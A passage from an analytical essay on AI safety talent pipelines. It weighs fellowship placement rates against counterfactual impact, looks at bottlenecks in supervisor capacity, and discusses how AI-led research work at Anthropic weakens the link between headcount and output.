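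BlueDot's study is the most informative because BlueDot tried to trace everyone it had accepted and recorded what they were doing beforehand. It found 18 people who already worked on AI safety in 2022 and 123 who did so roughly full-time by early 2024, though it counted more than technical research. BlueDot also didn't record attendance reliably in 2022, so some of the 342 people in the study may have dropped out after a week or two.

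Few of these outcomes involve capabilities research. In MATS's 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) reported working on it. The share was 10% in later figures for MATS alumni, and Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. A programme that moves eight people into safety and one into capabilities may well do more good than harm, but a placement rate that counts only the eight leaves out part of the programme's effect.

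### Would they have joined anyway?

A placement rate is the share of participants who work in the field afterwards. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference it made:

effect = share who join after the programme − share who would have joined without it

A fellowship's placement rate can be much higher than its effect on recruitment, because fellowships select people who already want to work in AI safety and are good at the work. For example, a programme that admitted only people with job offers could place everybody without changing how many people enter the field.

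After BlueDot's course, the number of its students working on AI safety rose by 105, or 31% of those accepted. Of these, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them find good jobs sooner and do them better. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not otherwise have joined. So the effect could be about 20 people, or 6% of those accepted, rather than 105. The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total, which is £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20.

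The course may have brought more or fewer than 20 people into AI safety. Many people who intend to change careers never do, so some of the 85 might not have joined without the course. But interest in AI safety rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so some of the 20 might have joined without any course. BlueDot accepted 342 of 450 applications. Checking what happened to the other 108 applicants would have given it at least a rough comparison, although they were presumably weaker candidates.

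MATS asks participants what they would have done without the programme. Up to 37% of those in its winter 2023–24 programme expected they would otherwise have spent the winter on independent alignment research. In its 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" could cover almost any level of doubt. One respondent thought they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure whether the change was for the better. People are also poor judges of what they would have done, and may give too much credit to a programme that paid them and introduced them to their colleagues.

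A programme can help its participants get hired without enlarging the field. Suppose a safety organisation has one vacancy and two equally good applicants, and hires the one with a reference from a fellowship mentor. Her fellowship counts a placement, but without it the organisation would have hired the other applicant. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 respondents said the programme had helped by improving their skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 through connections and 21 through a mentor's reference. Better skills can make someone worth hiring for a job that would otherwise have stayed open. A stronger CV or a reference may only change who gets the job, unless it reassures an employer who would otherwise have hired nobody.

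Founders differ from other graduates because they create jobs. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS", and MATS reports that 10% of its earlier alumni have founded an AI safety organisation. McAleese's tables suggest that most of the field's growth came from new organisations. A few founders could therefore account for more of a programme's effect on headcount than all its other graduates, though some would have founded their organisations without the programme.

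A fellowship could measure its effect on participants by admitting the clearly strongest applicants as usual, then drawing lots among those near the cut-off. If 40 people entered the draw, and 15 of the 20 admitted and 10 of the 20 rejected worked in AI safety two years later, the placement rate would be 75% and the effect 25 percentage points.

With so few people, the margin of error would be about 29 points, so the result could easily be chance. Pooling several programmes until each group had 200 people would reduce the margin to about nine points. Some rejected applicants would get into other fellowships, so the lottery would measure the value of one more place rather than the value of having fellowships at all. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and probably has enough borderline candidates to try a lottery.

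### Where candidates get stuck

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the hiring review. Pivotal puts its rate at about 3% and that of similar programmes at 1% to 5%. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026, or 5.5% of applications. These rates understate an applicant's chance of getting into at least one programme, because many people apply to several. If 1,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, each with 30 places, every programme accepts 3%, but up to 300 of them (30%) can get a place.

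According to the hiring review, many fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for. They may get too few good applicants, or miss some because they have thousands of applications and only minutes to read each one. The review favours more training programmes if they attract senior people or fill particular gaps, such as information security, which AI companies asked for in nearly half of their postings on the 80,000 Hours board.

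A fellowship graduate then needs an employer with time to supervise. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the main constraint on technical organisations is a shortage of senior people who can guide juniors. Even an organisation with money to hire can't take on many newcomers at once without supervising them less well, so it looks for people who can work alone from the start. Since a bad hire takes up senior people's limited time, it also relies heavily on recommendations from researchers it trusts.

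The supply of supervisors could limit the whole field. In a hypothetical field of 600 researchers, if one in five can supervise and each supervisor takes on two newcomers a year, there is room for 240 newcomers a year. Doubling the number of fellowship graduates would not change that. Recruiting 30 more supervisors would make room for 60 more. Moving 30 capable researchers into research management might do the same, and according to the hiring review, that role doesn't require an outstanding researcher.

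MATS's interviews are limited as evidence because MATS chose the organisations, reported general impressions instead of numbers, and has an interest in the conclusion that extended fellowships help employers judge candidates. Some employers wanted to observe candidates for longer than three months, while others preferred four-week trials that would let them test four or five times as many people. A few large organisations said they could supervise more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

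80,000 Hours' *Survey results* is compatible with MATS because its advice that people don't need ten or more years of experience excludes technical research jobs. It reports on 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, several of whom thought that one to three years of relevant work plus a short course or fellowship could be enough for other roles. The leaders found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and Europeans who know about AI. A field can lack most of these people and still have a surplus of junior technical researchers.

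Interviews published in 2026 suggest that many experienced professionals from other fields have trouble getting into AI safety, which is surprising if experienced people are scarce. Eighteen of the 25 interviews were with professionals trying to enter the field, who had about 15 years' experience on average. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, and seven said they could no longer justify the effort. Five had started their own projects instead.

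One employer reported receiving 670 applications for a single post, and another said it regularly found at least 20 people in a round who looked qualified. A third said that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

Most of the interviewees had responded to an earlier article about hiring problems, so people who had struggled were probably overrepresented. Many came from operations, policy, law or communications, and their difficulties may not be a good guide to what an experienced machine learning researcher would face. The senior experience missing from technical jobs is mostly in research, which a manager from another industry can't easily supply. The interviews are better evidence that the field wastes applicants' time than that it rejects the senior researchers it needs.

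### More people, more research?

Recruitment is meant to increase the amount of useful research, and headcount is only a proxy for that. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese tried to connect the two with Lotka's law, which describes how unevenly researchers publish:

Y = C ÷ Xⁿ

Lotka's law is Y = C/Xⁿ, where Y is the number of people who publish exactly X articles, C is the number who publish one, and n determines how quickly Y falls as X rises. McAleese fitted the law to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum and got C = 80 and n = 2.3. By this formula, about 80 people wrote one post, 16 wrote two and six wrote three. Total output is the number of people at each level multiplied by the posts each wrote, summed over all levels. When he doubled C, total output doubled.

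Doubling C doubles the sum whatever the data look like, because every term in the formula contains C. McAleese in effect assumed that new researchers would have the same mix of productivity as existing ones, when whether they would is what one would want to find out.

The formula also implies that a few people write a large share of the posts. If nobody writes more than 20 posts, it gives about 113 authors and 207 posts, with the seven or so authors who have five or more posts writing 30% of the total. Adding 113 newcomers with the same distribution of posts per author would double the total to 414, but if each newcomer wrote only one post, it would rise by 55%, to 320. McAleese warned that more posts don't necessarily mean faster progress, and that extra people help most when they can divide a problem into parts and work on them separately.

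AI systems now further weaken the link between headcount and output. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on over 90% of the work, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

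If the 26% took no human time and people did everything else at their old pace, the same staff could produce 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. The real multiplier could be lower, because supervision takes time, or much higher, because Claude also speeds up much of the remaining 74%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller.

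The 26% figure is also a new kind of measurement, which Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages, and it covers all AI research and development, not just safety research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI systems to rate AI's work carries risks. A different method might therefore give a very different figure, but a rise from below 1% to about a quarter in six months is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

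A more direct example from safety research is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in about 800 hours of combined running time, roughly ten times the hours two people work in a week. The computing cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

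A safety team's output therefore depends increasingly on its computing power and on how well its members choose problems. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, or about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic called these conservative estimates, and some safety research needs little computing. But if the split is typical, most of the extra research capacity goes to other work. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. The safety field would have had to double its output over the same year to keep pace.

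AI may also change who the field needs to recruit. Employers told MATS they currently want people who can run experiments quickly on an established research plan. Within two to five years, they expect to need fewer juniors for technical tasks and to place more value on judgement about which research is worth doing. They also said senior engineers are much better than juniors at spotting faults in AI-written code. Fellowships may be training many people for jobs that will soon be scarce, although MATS has not formally checked how accurate its interviewees' earlier predictions were.

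### Has recruitment worked?

One argument for this view is the growth of the field. By McAleese's counts, it at least doubled between 2022 and 2025, and it is larger than he thought if those counts missed as many people as the alumni figures suggest. Thousands of people apply for fellowships. Most alumni of the best-known ones appear to stay in the field, and some have started organisations that employ others. A shortage of supervisors is normal in a field where more than half the researchers may have arrived within three years, and it should ease as they gain experience.

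A critic would reply that the field has recruited applicants rather than researchers, training perhaps 2,000 people a year for a few hundred jobs while senior posts stay open and experienced people give up. On this view, many of the people placed would have found those jobs anyway, or took jobs that other good candidates would have filled. Meanwhile, AI is taking over the tasks that juniors do, and the companies whose systems the field is supposed to make safe have grown much faster than the field.

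The critic makes a strong case that there is a gap between training and jobs, but a weaker one that fellowships achieve little. A programme that places only a quarter of its graduates can still be worth its cost if few of them would have joined the field without it. The optimist's case has a similar weakness, since a programme that places 80% may have almost no effect if most of them would have joined anyway. Both accounts fit the published numbers, which don't include what participants would have done otherwise or how many researchers leave each year.

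The number of leavers would be much easier to find out. McAleese's 2025 table lists 66 active organisations. Each could report how many researchers it hired from outside the field in the past year, how many left the field, and how many research posts have been open for more than six months. If together they had hired 600 newcomers, the critic would be wrong about the shortage of jobs. If they had hired 150 and had 200 long-standing vacancies, more fellowships for beginners would be a poor use of money.
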